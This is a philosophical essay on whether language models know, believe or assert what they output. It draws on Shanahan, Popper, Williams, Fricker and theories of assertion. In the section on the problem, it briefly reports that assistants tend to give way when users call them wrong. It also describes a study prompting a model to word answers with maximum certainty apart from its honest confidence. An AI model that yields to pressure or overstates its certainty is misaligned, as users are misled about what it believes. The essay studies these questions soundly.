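# Does a language model know what it says? Assessing knowledge when no author stands behind the text

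## What does it mean to say that a language model knows something?

A language model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples, whose basic task is to predict the next piece of a text. The term also covers the systems that companies build on these networks, including conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these assistants factual questions, act on the replies, and naturally say that the model "knows" one thing and doesn't know another. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that can be literally true. Some of the disagreement is about the machines, but much of it is about what knowledge is, which philosophers were already debating before computers existed.

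Suppose a user asks an assistant where the Koraku-en Garden is, and the assistant answers "Okayama". The answer is correct, since the garden lies behind Okayama Castle, according to *Introduction to Okayama Korakuen Garden* from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for land and tourism. If a friend gave this answer, we would say that the friend knew where the garden was, but if we read it in a guidebook, we would say only that the guidebook was right.

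### How the answer comes about

Pre-training uses a body of text that often runs to trillions of words from websites, books and articles. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the tokens before it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers on its connections, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. If the network gave "Okayama" a probability of 0.5 after "The Koraku-en Garden is in", the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.9, it is about 0.11. The penalty depends only on this probability, not on whether the text is true. "Okayama"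 still becomes probable because the garden is in Okayama, and so most people who wrote about it said it was there.

Researchers can partly trace what happens inside a language model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a network gets from "Michael Jordan plays" to "basketball". One component carries information about "Michael" forward to the position of "Jordan". Others combine the two names and retrieve what the weights associate with the pair, including basketball. Another component carries this information to the last position, where it makes the word "basketball" more probable. A model presumably gets from "Koraku-en" to "Okayama" in a similar way.

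After pre-training alone, a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. One remedy is to give it a script to continue. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes a hidden opening that introduces a conversation between a user and BOT, a clever and knowledgeable AI agent, followed by a few sample questions and answers. The software adds the real question and leaves BOT's next line blank. Developers then retrain the network on dialogues of this kind. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that at Anthropic this post-training reinforces helpful and accurate responses and makes inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the resulting model as "adept at predicting what this Assistant character might say".

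The last step is sampling. Suppose the network gives "Okayama" a probability of 96% and "Tokyo", which also has a Korakuen garden, 3% (these figures are invented). Unless the operator has set the system to always pick the most likely token, it picks at random according to these probabilities, so about three in a hundred users get "Tokyo" from the same network.

### Who or what would know it?

Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues against attributing knowledge to the trained network, even though the link between the garden and the city sits somewhere in its weights. He separates the bare model, meaning the architecture and the trained weights, from the system that developers build around it. In his example, a person called Bob and a system called BOT are both asked which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer "Burundi". The bare model inside BOT has at best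 learned that the word "Burundi" is likely to follow a certain string of words, and he calls it a category mistake to confuse this with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone who completes "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little" has likewise predicted a word without stating a fact. He accepts that the model stores or encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because developers pre-train a network to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Post-training optimises for other things as well, and a training objective doesn't fully describe the mechanism that training produces. Shanahan had anticipated the point about post-training. He wrote that the resulting model still models the distribution of words, but with a tilt towards words that human raters approve of. That seems right but incomplete. If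 the raters approve of true answers, the tilt is partly towards truth, and we can't determine from the training recipe alone whether something in the network tracks truth.

He is more lenient about the whole system. He thinks it at least makes sense to suppose that a system has beliefs, though a simple question-answerer like BOT has none, because it cannot revise its outputs in the light of evidence from the world. He allows that talk of belief would be more compelling for a system that regularly consulted outside sources. Assistants that search the web are now common, but to keep the case simple, the one in the garden example looked nothing up.

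The assistant, the character whose lines the network produces, is another candidate. Marks and colleagues think it risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the character, much as readers discuss what the people in a novel believe. A character's apparent beliefs can differ from the information stored in the network. If the network is instructed to write the part of a lost tourist, it may put the garden in Kyoto although its weights still link the garden to Okayama. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that if one instruction to act as a villain inverts the apparent beliefs, they look more like predictions tied to a context than like a state of mind. A character's knowledge may also exist only within the fiction, as does Sherlock Holmes's ability to tell 140 kinds of tobacco ash apart.

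Hardware is a poor candidate for what a user is talking to, because a provider may process one reply in New York and the next in Texas, on chips that serve many other users at the same time. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers therefore argues that the user is talking to a virtual entity, which he calls a thread, tied to the memory of a single conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world and is still real. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that too little connects one step of processing with the next, and that the persisting conversation partner is an illusion, a position that Keeling and Street (2026) call illusionism about characters. Beckmann and Butlin reply that in Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000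 separate channels from earlier positions, which carry much more than the written transcript preserves.

A large number of channels falls short of a mind. The conversation is also an odd place to look for what knows about the garden, because the link to Okayama was in the weights before the user typed anything and is available in every other conversation. The thread is a better candidate for knowing what the user mentions along the way, such as the date of the trip. Perhaps the choice of knower should vary with the thing known. In a later essay, *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan takes a similarly flexible view of selfhood. He considers locating a self in the abstract model or within one conversation, and does not expect to find the right answer inside the machine.

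The remaining candidates are outside the system that produced the answer. The text itself, the word "Okayama" on a screen, carries information but has no beliefs. The company that trained the assistant could take responsibility for the output, in public or in court, but perhaps nobody on its staff has heard of the garden. Many of the people who wrote the training text did know where the garden is, some from having walked round it, but none of them was answering this user.

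### What knowing requires

Philosophers usually write a knowledge claim as "S knows that p", where S is the knower and p is what S knows, here that the Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the traditional analysis: S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p. The truth condition is easily met here. The belief condition excludes someone who has read the right answer but doesn't accept it, and the justification condition excludes a lucky guesser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge* point out that S need not have argued for p or tried to show it; the belief just has to have the property of being justified. So if the assistant could give no reasons for "Okayama", that would do little to settle whether it knows the answer.

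The three conditions are not enough. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), Gettier imagined that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he has ten coins in his own pocket without realising it. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good grounds for it. Gettier argued that Smith still does not know it, because the coins that make it true are in his own pocket and he counted the ones in Jones's.

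Reliabilism is the view that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed it in 1979, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. A process is reliable if it usually yields true beliefs, as eyesight in good light does, unlike wishful thinking. This does not by itself resolve Smith's case, since believing company presidents may be fairly reliable. But a reliabilist assessing a language model would ask how often the process behind an answer gets that sort of question right. An assistant that answered "Okayama" to every question about a Japanese garden would be right about Koraku-en, but a reliabilist would not consider that answer justified, because the same process would get most other gardens wrong.

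Whether a language model is reliable may have no single answer, because a process can be reliable about where famous gardens are and unreliable about who designed them. LLMpedia, an encyclopedia written by language models, has two entries on the same Japanese garden, both written by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini from its weights with no look-up. LLMpedia's *Kōraku-en* and LLMpedia's *Korakuen Garden* both place it in Okayama and date its founding to 1687. Under "designer", both mention the feudal lord Ikeda Tsunamasa, but one adds a Yamada Sōko as inspiration and the other adds a Tsuda Nagatada. Two entries are only weak evidence of a difference in reliability.

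Reliability also doesn't show that a language model meets the belief condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Yet we don't say that a thermometer knows the temperature. Reliabilism in its usual form evaluates beliefs, so it applies to a language model only if the model has beliefs.

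Definitions of knowledge differ in how much belief they require. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turned five philosophical definitions into conditions that a language model must meet to know something. On one of them, which follows the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, knowledge is true belief, but a model that knows the garden is in Okayama must also accept everything that follows from that and nothing that contradicts it. On the loosest reading of another, a model knows whatever it outputs. When Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions, so two people could agree about everything a model outputs and still disagree about whether it knows anything.

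### The problem

Humble Knowledge's *Large Language Epistemology*, a blog essay, puts the difficulty in everyday terms. We trust a textbook because we trust its authors, and we trust a person who knows what they are talking about. A language model has no definite set of authors to fall back on, and it is unclear whether it believes anything. The essay's evidence is that assistants usually give way when a user tells them they are wrong, where a person with a real belief would defend it. Plenty of people give way too, so this evidence is weak, but the difficulty doesn't depend on it. With "agent" for something that acts on its own beliefs and goals, the argument goes:

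1. To assess knowledge as an agent's is to ask what a believer holds true and on what grounds.
2. A text believes nothing, but we hold it to the truth because an author stands behind it.
3. A model's output has neither a believer nor an author behind it.
4. So neither way of assessing knowledge applies to the output unchanged.

Premise 3 is the disputed one, and it denies two separate things, belief and commitment. To believe a claim is to take it to be true. A speaker who puts a claim forward commits to defending it if challenged, withdrawing it if refuted, and accepting blame if it was careless or false. A juror who keeps quiet has beliefs but no commitment. A press officer who reads out a statement may commit an employer to it without believing it. Similarly, a model might have beliefs about gardens even though nobody could hold it to them, or a company might stand behind "Okayama" even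 though nothing in the machine believed it.

Researchers have begun to ask models about commitment and belief separately. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has a model answer a question and then rate how defensible its answer is and how likely it is to be factually correct. The study treats the first rating as commitment and the second as belief. One set of instructions tells the model to word its answer with maximum certainty but still give an honest estimate of whether it is true. Both ratings are also model outputs, and rating an answer as highly defensible falls far short of accepting blame for it.

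The main replies to the argument reject different premises. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well, and they deny the part of premise 3 that says the output lacks a believer. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also deny it. On Millière and Buckner's account, they start from the everyday observation that models answer questions and infer the beliefs that answering presupposes. Chalmers takes an intermediate position, with "quasi-beliefs" that pass the interpretationist's test but need not be real beliefs. The other half of premise 3, that no one stands behind the output, is denied by anyone who treats the assistant as a company's spokesperson or counts the writers of the training text as the output's authors. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a stronger claim than premise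 3. They argue that without the right intentions the output has no literal meaning at all. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, can accept all the premises, since he holds that our talk with chatbots is make-believe.

Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul describe "instrumental knowledge", which consists in reliable success at a task. This concept challenges premise 1 as an account of knowledge in general. Critics of premise 2 reply that a reader can check "Okayama" against a map without caring who wrote the text.

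## How is a text judged for truth, and what does its author add?

A reader who checks "Okayama" against a map still relies on the people who surveyed the ground and drew the map. Readers of guidebooks, encyclopedias and news reports rely on other people in the same way. We expect the sentences in these kinds of non-fiction to be true, and we also expect the writer to have found out the facts, to mean what they wrote, and to admit it if they were wrong.

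### Four demands on non-fiction

Call these expectations the truth-telling standard. It has four parts:

1. The claims are true: things are the way the text describes them.
2. The claims rest on good grounds: the writer had evidence, or followed a method, that made them likely to be true.
3. The writer makes the claims sincerely, which means believing them.
4. Someone answers for the claims: a person or organisation is committed to defending them, withdrawing them or taking the blame, as the case requires.

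This fourfold division serves only to organize the discussion. The first three parts draw on *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), in which the philosopher Bernard Williams describes two "virtues of truth". Accuracy is doing your best to acquire true beliefs, and sincerity is letting what you say reveal what you believe. Accuracy covers the first two demands, truth and good grounds, from the writer's side, because an accurate writer aims for truth and should find good grounds in the process.

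Williams explains why people need both Accuracy and Sincerity by imagining a small society with a shared language, no writing and hardly any technology. Its members see different things from where they stand, so they do better if they pool their information. An observer can let the others down by not looking properly, since looking takes time and effort and may be dangerous. Accuracy keeps people from accepting "any belief-shaped thing that comes into their head". An observer can also look carefully and then keep quiet or lie, like a hunter who would rather save the prey he has found for his own family, and Sincerity guards against this.

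Neither virtue matters much when the hearer is as well placed as the speaker. Two people looking at the same cat don't need to trust each other about whether it is there. But people mostly read non-fiction to learn about things they are not looking at. In *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?* (2019, written in 1980), Susan Haack uses her own belief that the earth is round as an example. She read it somewhere or somebody told her, and her sources may have relied on others in turn.

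The four demands can come apart. Suppose three guidebook writers each print that the tea house by the garden gate is closed on Mondays:

- The first copied this from the sign on the door, but the owner had changed the hours and forgotten the sign. The claim is sincere and has decent grounds, and it is false.
- The second believed that the tea house was open on Mondays and wanted to send visitors to a cousin's café instead. Unknown to this writer, the owner had just started closing on Mondays. This is a lie that happens to be true.
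- The third had a gap to fill, assumed that places like that close on Mondays, and was right. This is a lucky guess in print.

The first writer's book is still the one to buy, even though only the first writer misleads anyone about the tea house. A guidebook contains hundreds of other claims, and the habits behind the second and third entries will produce false ones elsewhere. Grounds and sincerity matter to readers largely because readers can't check everything.

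A reviewer of Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses a case like the first one against him. Someone in the imaginary society shouts a warning about a bear, but the threat is always an enemy in a bear suit. The warning is sincere, as careful as anyone could expect, and keeps people alive, but it is false. The reviewer concludes that the two virtues can make a belief better and better justified without making it true. That seems right, and it is a reason to list truth as a separate demand.

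The role of the fourth demand is less clear, because a signature doesn't make a sentence any truer. Miranda Fricker, in *Group Testimony?*, concedes that someone's assurance doesn't help a hearer who already doubts that person. A dentist who pauses during treatment to say that he really is qualified makes a doubtful patient more doubtful. But she argues that the prospect of blame keeps people honest and careful, much as it encourages other good conduct. Williams similarly notes that we may trust someone simply because they expect to be punished for failing. So an author who answers for a text gives readers some reason to expect that it meets the other demands, and someone to complain to if it doesn't.

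### When the author is hard to find

An unsigned pamphlet might accuse a dye works of emptying its vats into the river. The accusation is true or false whoever wrote it, and the pamphlet can include its own evidence, such as photographs or copies of invoices. Somebody wrote it, sincerely or not, but readers cannot find out whether a rival firm paid for it, and nobody takes responsibility for it. The writer may have an excellent reason to stay anonymous, such as a job at the dye works, but readers can still reasonably want stronger evidence in the pamphlet than they would from a named reporter.

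Fricker describes the reader's position using Edward Craig's contrast between an informant, who tells us something, and a source of information, from which we merely read something off. She argues that someone who answers your question accepts responsibility for what you come to believe, and you can feel betrayed if they were lying or careless. A gallery visitor who listens in on another group's guide can learn just as much about the paintings, but has no such claim on the guide and uses the guide as an accurate gauge. Fricker compares this to using an anonymous booklet.

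A committee report has many named authors, but there may be no one who believes all of it. Members bargain over the wording and can end up with a paragraph that none of them would have written alone. Fricker asks when a group like this can itself tell us something. Her answer uses the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of a joint commitment, in which each member shows, perhaps tacitly, a willingness to do something as a body, and all of them know that the others have done so. A member who then simply stops taking part deserves a rebuke. On Fricker's account, a group is suited to testify on a subject when its members have jointly committed to being trustworthy about it.

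Fricker's example is a government committee that has to inform the public about the health risks of certain food additives. The commitment comes with the job, so no member needs to announce it. By publishing its report, the committee invites the public to trust it. Six months later, it emerges that some members accepted lavish hospitality from one of the manufacturers and softened their position on its products. In Fricker's view, the committee itself, and not only the members who accepted the hospitality, has betrayed any citizen who relied on the report.

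Fricker assumes that groups can have their own beliefs and intentions, and refers to a large literature on the question. A reader who doubts this can still accept much of her account. Committee members can oblige one another to be careful and honest without creating an extra mind that believes the report. If so, a group can be responsible for a text even when it is unclear who, if anyone, believes all of it.

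Not every organisation that supplies information makes this commitment. Fricker describes a news consultancy that tells readers nothing in its own name and only collates newspaper stories, citing the source of each. If a newspaper got a story wrong through its own fault, the newspaper has betrayed the reader. The consultancy has let the reader down if it muddled the dates and included last week's news in this week's summary.

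Fricker puts Wikipedia in the same class. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen had suggested that it might gradually become stable and self-regulating enough to testify as a group. Fricker agrees that it was becoming more reliable, but thinks this made it a good source of information, not yet a testifier. To be a testifier, it would need contributors who could jointly commit themselves to being trustworthy. Her verdict dates from about 2011, but better articles alone would not change it, because it doesn't depend on how many errors they contain.

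Wikipedia also suggests that answering for a text involves several jobs, which different people can do. One volunteer may write a sentence, another may change a date in it, and a third may add a reference. If a reader challenges the sentence, an editor who had no part in it may defend or remove it. A reader who finds a mistake can usually get it fixed, but no one accepts the blame for the article as a whole.

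Few people wonder who wrote a bus timetable, and software may have worked out most of the times. But the bus company clearly answers for it, because it published the timetable and runs the buses. Fricker quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady's comparison between testifying, which is vouching that something is so, and promising, which is vouching that one will make it so. A timetable partly does each. If the 9.05 bus regularly leaves at 9.20, the company can either change the printed time or run the bus on time, and passengers would prefer the second. The demand for sincerity also applies to the company, since it could print times that its managers know the drivers cannot keep.

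### Why a novel is exempt

A novelist who moves the Koraku-en Garden to Kyoto has neither made a mistake nor told a lie. A text is fiction because of how its author offers it to readers, not because it is false. Another novel may correctly place the garden in Okayama, and a guidebook that places it in Kyoto is still non-fiction, though inaccurate. On a well-known account by the philosopher John Searle, a novelist only pretends to assert things and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The novelist invites readers to imagine that the garden is in Kyoto without claiming that it is, and so doesn't need to have grounds for the statement, believe it, or answer for its truth.

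The same words can therefore be a false report in one setting and harmless in another. Williams mentions a story, possibly a myth, that in some regions a stranger who asks for directions gets an encouraging answer instead of a correct one. He thinks such a custom could last only if there were always enough strangers who didn't know about it and were misled, or if everyone heard the answers as cheerful pictures and not as attempts at the truth. In the second case the answers would be something like fiction.

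Whether a text is fiction thus depends on an understanding shared by writers and readers, which has developed over time. Williams argues in *Why Philosophy Needs History*, an essay in the London Review of Books, that the invention of writing forced people to sort stories about the distant past into those presented as true and those that were myth or legend. He thinks people in oral cultures had not yet had to draw this distinction, not that they were confused about it. In his view, drawing it was an advance that let people do something new.

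Once the distinction between what happened and what is only a story is in place, a reader can't remove it by not caring. Carlos Castaneda presented his books on shamanism as accounts of his own experience, and many people doubted them. Williams quotes a commentator who did not mind whether the reported events ever "took place". He accepts that this indifference may be all right but objects to the quotation marks. A reader is free to enjoy the books as stories, but the events either happened or they did not, and Castaneda claimed that they had.

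One book can also contain both kinds of writing. Williams says that part of his story, including the imaginary society, is fiction and that other parts are history, and he claims that the fiction is helpful. Similarly, when a historical novelist adds an afterword on which characters really lived, the truth-telling standard applies to the afterword but not to the chapters.

### Popper's knowledge without a knower

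All these texts have people somewhere behind them. The philosopher of science Karl Popper, in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968), argued that a book can contain knowledge even if nobody wrote it and nobody ever reads it. He distinguished three "worlds": physical objects and states, such as paper and ink; states of mind, including beliefs; and the contents of thought, including theories, problems, arguments and what is in books and journals. Someone who says "I know" is talking about the second world, while an examiner who certifies that a thesis contributes to knowledge is talking about the third. Popper called knowledge in the third world objective knowledge, and held that it doesn't depend on anyone believing it, asserting it or claiming to know it.

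Popper's opponents replied that theories and books are just expressions of states of mind, or tools for producing such states in other people. He answered with two thought experiments. In the first, a disaster destroys all our machines and tools, and all memory of how to make or use them, but leaves the libraries and our ability to learn from them. After much suffering, civilisation could recover. In the second, the disaster destroys the libraries too, and recovery takes many thousands of years. Popper took the difference to show that the third world is real and partly independent of us. It certainly shows that the contents of libraries matter. But the survivors in the first case can still learn from books, so an opponent can say that the books matter because there are people left to read them.

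Popper's example closest to a language model's output is a set of logarithm tables, which people used before pocket calculators to turn multiplication into addition. He imagined a computer that calculates and prints a series of these tables, perhaps to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive the books but find them too cumbersome to use. Years may pass before anyone opens one, and nobody may ever look at many of the figures. Yet he wrote that each figure "contains what I call 'objective knowledge'", and added that whether he was entitled to use that name was of no interest.

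The truth-telling standard mostly doesn't apply to these tables. The figures can be right or wrong, but nobody sincerely put them forward one by one, and Popper's argument doesn't require anyone to take responsibility for them. He would not have seen that as a loss. In his account of science, people start with a problem, propose a tentative theory, try to eliminate its errors by argument and experiment, and arrive at new problems. They judge the theory by how well it withstands this criticism and testing. They need not believe it, and Popper pointed out that one can criticise a theory without doubting it.

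Popper used the word "knowledge" in an unusual way. He thought that almost every book resembles the tables, and that what a book contains is objective knowledge whether it is "true or false, useful or useless". On the traditional analysis, nobody can know something false. Popper's view therefore doesn't show that a true sentence without an author is knowledge in the ordinary sense, because a false one would also count as objective knowledge. But he does show that people can look for errors in a text without first asking who believed it. That counts against premise 2, on which we hold a text to the truth because an author stands behind it.

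The main objection is that a book is only paper with black marks until someone understands it, and that its contents become knowledge when a person can grasp and use them. Popper answered that a wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left, and a bird's nest is a bird's nest even if no bird ever lived in it. In the same way, something is a book because someone could understand it. He imagined that humans die out and that civilised visitors from space later find the unread logarithm tables and decipher them. He argued that the tables were a book all along, although no thinking creature had composed or read them. He conceded that somebody must be able, in principle, to grasp what the book contains.

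With this concession, the two sides are closer than they sound. Both accept that marks nobody could understand contain no knowledge, and Popper would not deny that an unread table has helped nobody. They still disagree about whether contents that somebody could grasp, but nobody has, should be called knowledge, though Popper had said he didn't care what they were called.

Haack thinks Popper left the people who know things out of the theory of knowledge, and so could not explain how scientists make mistakes or learn from one another. It takes a person to notice a wrong figure in a table. Someone also has to decide whether a surprising result refutes a theory or comes from a faulty experiment, since no formal rule settles that. Haack also argues that the third world cannot be both independent of us and our own creation. Popper would reply that it is only partly independent. He said that people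 invented the sequence of whole numbers but had to discover which of them are prime. This seems a fair answer for mathematics, but it does less to answer Haack's point about mistakes, because Popper's own method depends on people who find errors and remove them.

Mathematics is also the easiest case for a text without an author. The common logarithm of 2 is about 0.30103, and a reader who can do the calculation can check this figure as well as whoever printed it, like the two people looking at the same cat. But a reader in another country cannot calculate where a garden is. Someone had to go there, or hear from someone who had. If a computer printed "Okayama" next to the name of the garden "Koraku-en", Popper could say that the line had a content and that the content was true. To find out whether it was more than a lucky guess, one would have to ask how the computer came to print it.

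## Can an output assert anything if nobody stands behind it?

A computer that prints "Okayama" next to the name of a garden, "Koraku-en", may only be filling in a table. But when a user asks where the garden is and an assistant replies that it is in Okayama, the reply looks like an attempt to tell the user something. Philosophers call putting a claim forward as true an assertion, and it takes more than producing a true sentence. In *Chatting with Bots*, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024) mention two cases where a true sentence is produced but nobody asserts it: someone says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone, and ants happen to spell out the same words in the sand.

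### What makes a sentence an assertion

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts theories of assertion according to whether they define it by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it. Most of the debate about chatbots concerns norms, commitments and the speaker's intentions, which are one kind of cause.

The intention theory goes back to the philosophers Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, gives a version on which a speaker asserts that it is raining by uttering a sentence with that conventional meaning and intending to cause a belief in the hearer, partly through the hearer's recognition of that intention. The last condition excludes cases such as a man leaving a wet umbrella for his wife to find, hoping she won't guess that he put it there on purpose. He wants her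 to believe that it is raining, but he hasn't told her so.

Norm theories define assertion by a rule. In Timothy Williamson's version, one must assert only what one knows, while rival versions require belief, justification or truth instead. A liar breaks the rule but still asserts, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. But a speaker asserts something only if the rule applies to them. Someone who picks up the ball while clearing the pitch commits no foul, because they aren't playing.

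The philosopher Robert Brandom explains assertion in terms of commitment. On his account, a friend who asserts that the garden is in Okayama takes on a duty to give reasons if challenged, and licenses others to rely on the claim. If you repeat it to your sister and she asks how you know, you can refer her to your friend, who must then give her the reasons. Your friend also cannot go on to say that the garden is in Kyoto without giving up the earlier claim. Brandom holds that these commitments are social statuses, which exist because people treat one another as bound by them, somewhat as a banknote is money because people accept it.

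Brandom's description leaves out the speaker's inner life, so it looks like the theory most favourable to machines. If users hold an assistant to its answers and it responds as a committed speaker would, perhaps it has the status of one. The computational linguist David Schlangen draws the opposite lesson in his lecture slides *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* (2025). He stresses that breaking a commitment must have consequences for the speaker, from causing mild annoyance to losing one's freedom, so a speaker to whom nothing can happen has made no commitment.

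Cappelen and Dever suspect that all these theories are too closely modelled on human beings. They propose to abstract from the human case until some notion of assertion fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would have to work out this more abstract theory and then show that it is better than the existing ones, and that Cappelen and Dever attempt neither. Without the second step, the proposal risks changing the meaning of "assertion" to get the desired answer.

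### A speaker with something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, give the most detailed version of the worry about consequences. They argue that anything capable of assertion must produce outputs with a descriptive function, which roughly means that the outputs are there to match how things are. They also require that the agents it interacts with be able to sanction it when it breaks the norms of assertion.

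The outputs of a network that has only been pre-trained lack a descriptive function, since their function is at most to be probable. Developers may change this when they fine-tune the network for correctness or for "groundedness", which means keeping to what reliable sources support. Butlin and Viebahn accept that a fine-tuned model's outputs may have the function of being true, but they deny that the model asserts anything, because nobody can penalize it.

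Butlin and Viebahn list three conditions for sanctioning a speaker: hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet part of this list, since people notice which assistants get things right, and human ratings shape a network during post-training. But Butlin and Viebahn think nothing can be bad for a system without interests. To have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some feature of itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think current chatbots meet either condition.

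They support the third condition with the example of an imaginary thermometer. It has a button for reporting wrong readings, and after enough complaints it cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its credibility and it adjusts in response, but it still seems wrong to say that the thermometer asserts the room is at 19 degrees, or to say that pressing the button punishes it.

The example shows that improving after complaints isn't enough for assertion. It is less clear that the thermometer fails to assert because it has no interests, since it also can't explain a reading, defend it or compare it with yesterday's. Hearers may also penalise careless speakers mainly to make them more careful. If so, and if low ratings make a network's answers more accurate, hearers get much of what they wanted without anyone suffering.

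Schlangen considers the suggestion that a named model such as Claude does face consequences, since users may leave and the developer may retrain it. He grants that this gives some semblance of accountability, "but only in aggregate". Improving the model later does not help a traveller who has already gone to the wrong city because of one bad answer. Schlangen worries that a user who passes such an answer on to others, expecting to be able to refer them back to the speaker, will find that the user alone is responsible for it.

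### Asserting a little

Williams and Bayne think both sides have a strong case. In support of the view that chatbots make assertions, they point out that chatbots remain in use partly because their outputs are informative often enough. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, such as asking a question, giving a warning or telling a story. People who complain about "hallucinations" mean falsehoods presented as facts, not the plot of a story they asked for. Assistants also behave much as asserters do, in that they usually explain and defend their answers, avoid flatly contradicting themselves, and back down when shown to be wrong.

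Williams and Bayne set out four objections. Chatbots may not understand their outputs. They may lack beliefs and intentions. They may be unable to keep track of what their hearers think. And the norms of assertion may not apply to them, as Butlin and Viebahn argue.

Williams and Bayne start their own solution with toddlers. A small child who is asked what she did today says "zoo!" She only partly understands what a zoo is, has little idea of what her listener already knows, and has no reputation for accuracy to protect. They find it forced to insist that she either asserts in full or doesn't assert at all, so they call what she does proto-assertion. A proto-asserter has only some of the features of an asserter, or has them only to a limited degree, like a child who can take a few wobbly steps.

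Williams and Bayne put chatbots in the same category, though not for all the same reasons. A blind person can partly understand "red" from how the word connects with other words, and a model trained on text may do the same. Whether models have anything like beliefs is an open question, but Williams and Bayne think some internal states are at least somewhat belief-like. For intentions, they cite work by Eric Todd and colleagues, who found compact internal states that correspond to tasks, such as translating English into Spanish or naming a country's capital. The experimenters could start or interrupt a task across a wide range of texts by altering the corresponding state. This resembles one function of an intention, guiding action, but falls well short of intending to inform somebody.

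The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anyone can partly perform a speech act. On their view, asserting is like betting, and it is hard to see what half a bet would be. The comparison fits commitment better than understanding. A child can come to understand the word "zoo" gradually, but when someone challenges a claim, it helps to know whether anybody is obliged to answer. Even that obligation can come in degrees, since we expect a seven-year-old to explain herself more than a toddler and less than an adult.

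Another difficulty is that "proto-assertion" groups together cases that matter differently to a hearer. The toddler's understanding is weak, but a parent nearby can say whether the toddler really went to the zoo. The assistant can fluently defend almost anything, and there may be no one nearby who knows whether it is true. Williams and Bayne acknowledge that the two have different profiles but don't say which is closer to full assertion. Their category describes the mixed evidence well, but a user can't learn from it which of the usual expectations are safe to keep.

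### Respect for the person asking

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts with an objection to arguments that only list the mental states a model lacks. A defender of chatbots can concede that a model has no real intentions and call its outputs "quasi-assertions". If a recorded airport announcement about a delay informs passengers just as well when a computer makes it, the missing intention may not matter to how they learn about the delay.

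Almotahari therefore asks how people pass on knowledge when an assertion goes as it should. He argues that the speaker then has "discursive respect" for the hearer, a disposition to give proper weight to what the hearer is trying to find out and to speak accordingly. This is his reading of Grice's idea that conversation is cooperative. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, participants who are shown respect owe it in return, because taking it without giving any is freeloading. Suppose you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether they need help, and when they begin to explain, you say you were just curious and walk off. You have wronged the stranger by not doing your part in a conversation you started.

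If you close the browser tab while an assistant is halfway through its answer, you owe it no apology. Almotahari infers that the assistant has no discursive respect for you, since if it did, you would owe it some in return. On his view, it therefore can't be a cooperative speaker, and so it can't assert, because he reserves the word "assertion" for the way cooperative speakers pass on knowledge.

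Almotahari's judgement about the tab seems right, but other explanations fit it. Closing the tab may be harmless because nothing can harm the assistant, however well it tracks what the user wants to know. Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect to creatures that disrespect can hurt. He also makes exceptions for very young children and pets, to whom we can show such respect without a right to the same in return, because their abilities differ so much from ours. A defender of chatbots could ask for the reverse exception, for a speaker that serves our aims and has none of its own for us to frustrate. Almotahari would answer that this is no longer the human way of passing on knowledge. That may be true, but his argument then depends largely on his narrow definition of assertion, which also excludes small children.

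### Words without intentions

If an output has no meaning, the question of whether it is an assertion doesn't arise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ordinary cases of ambiguity to defend the more radical position that outputs have no meaning. In one, a speaker called Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally take her to mean that. They think most people would still judge that what she said is false. Her intention determines which kind of bat she meant, so if a model produces the same sentence without intending either kind, nothing determines which one the sentence is about.

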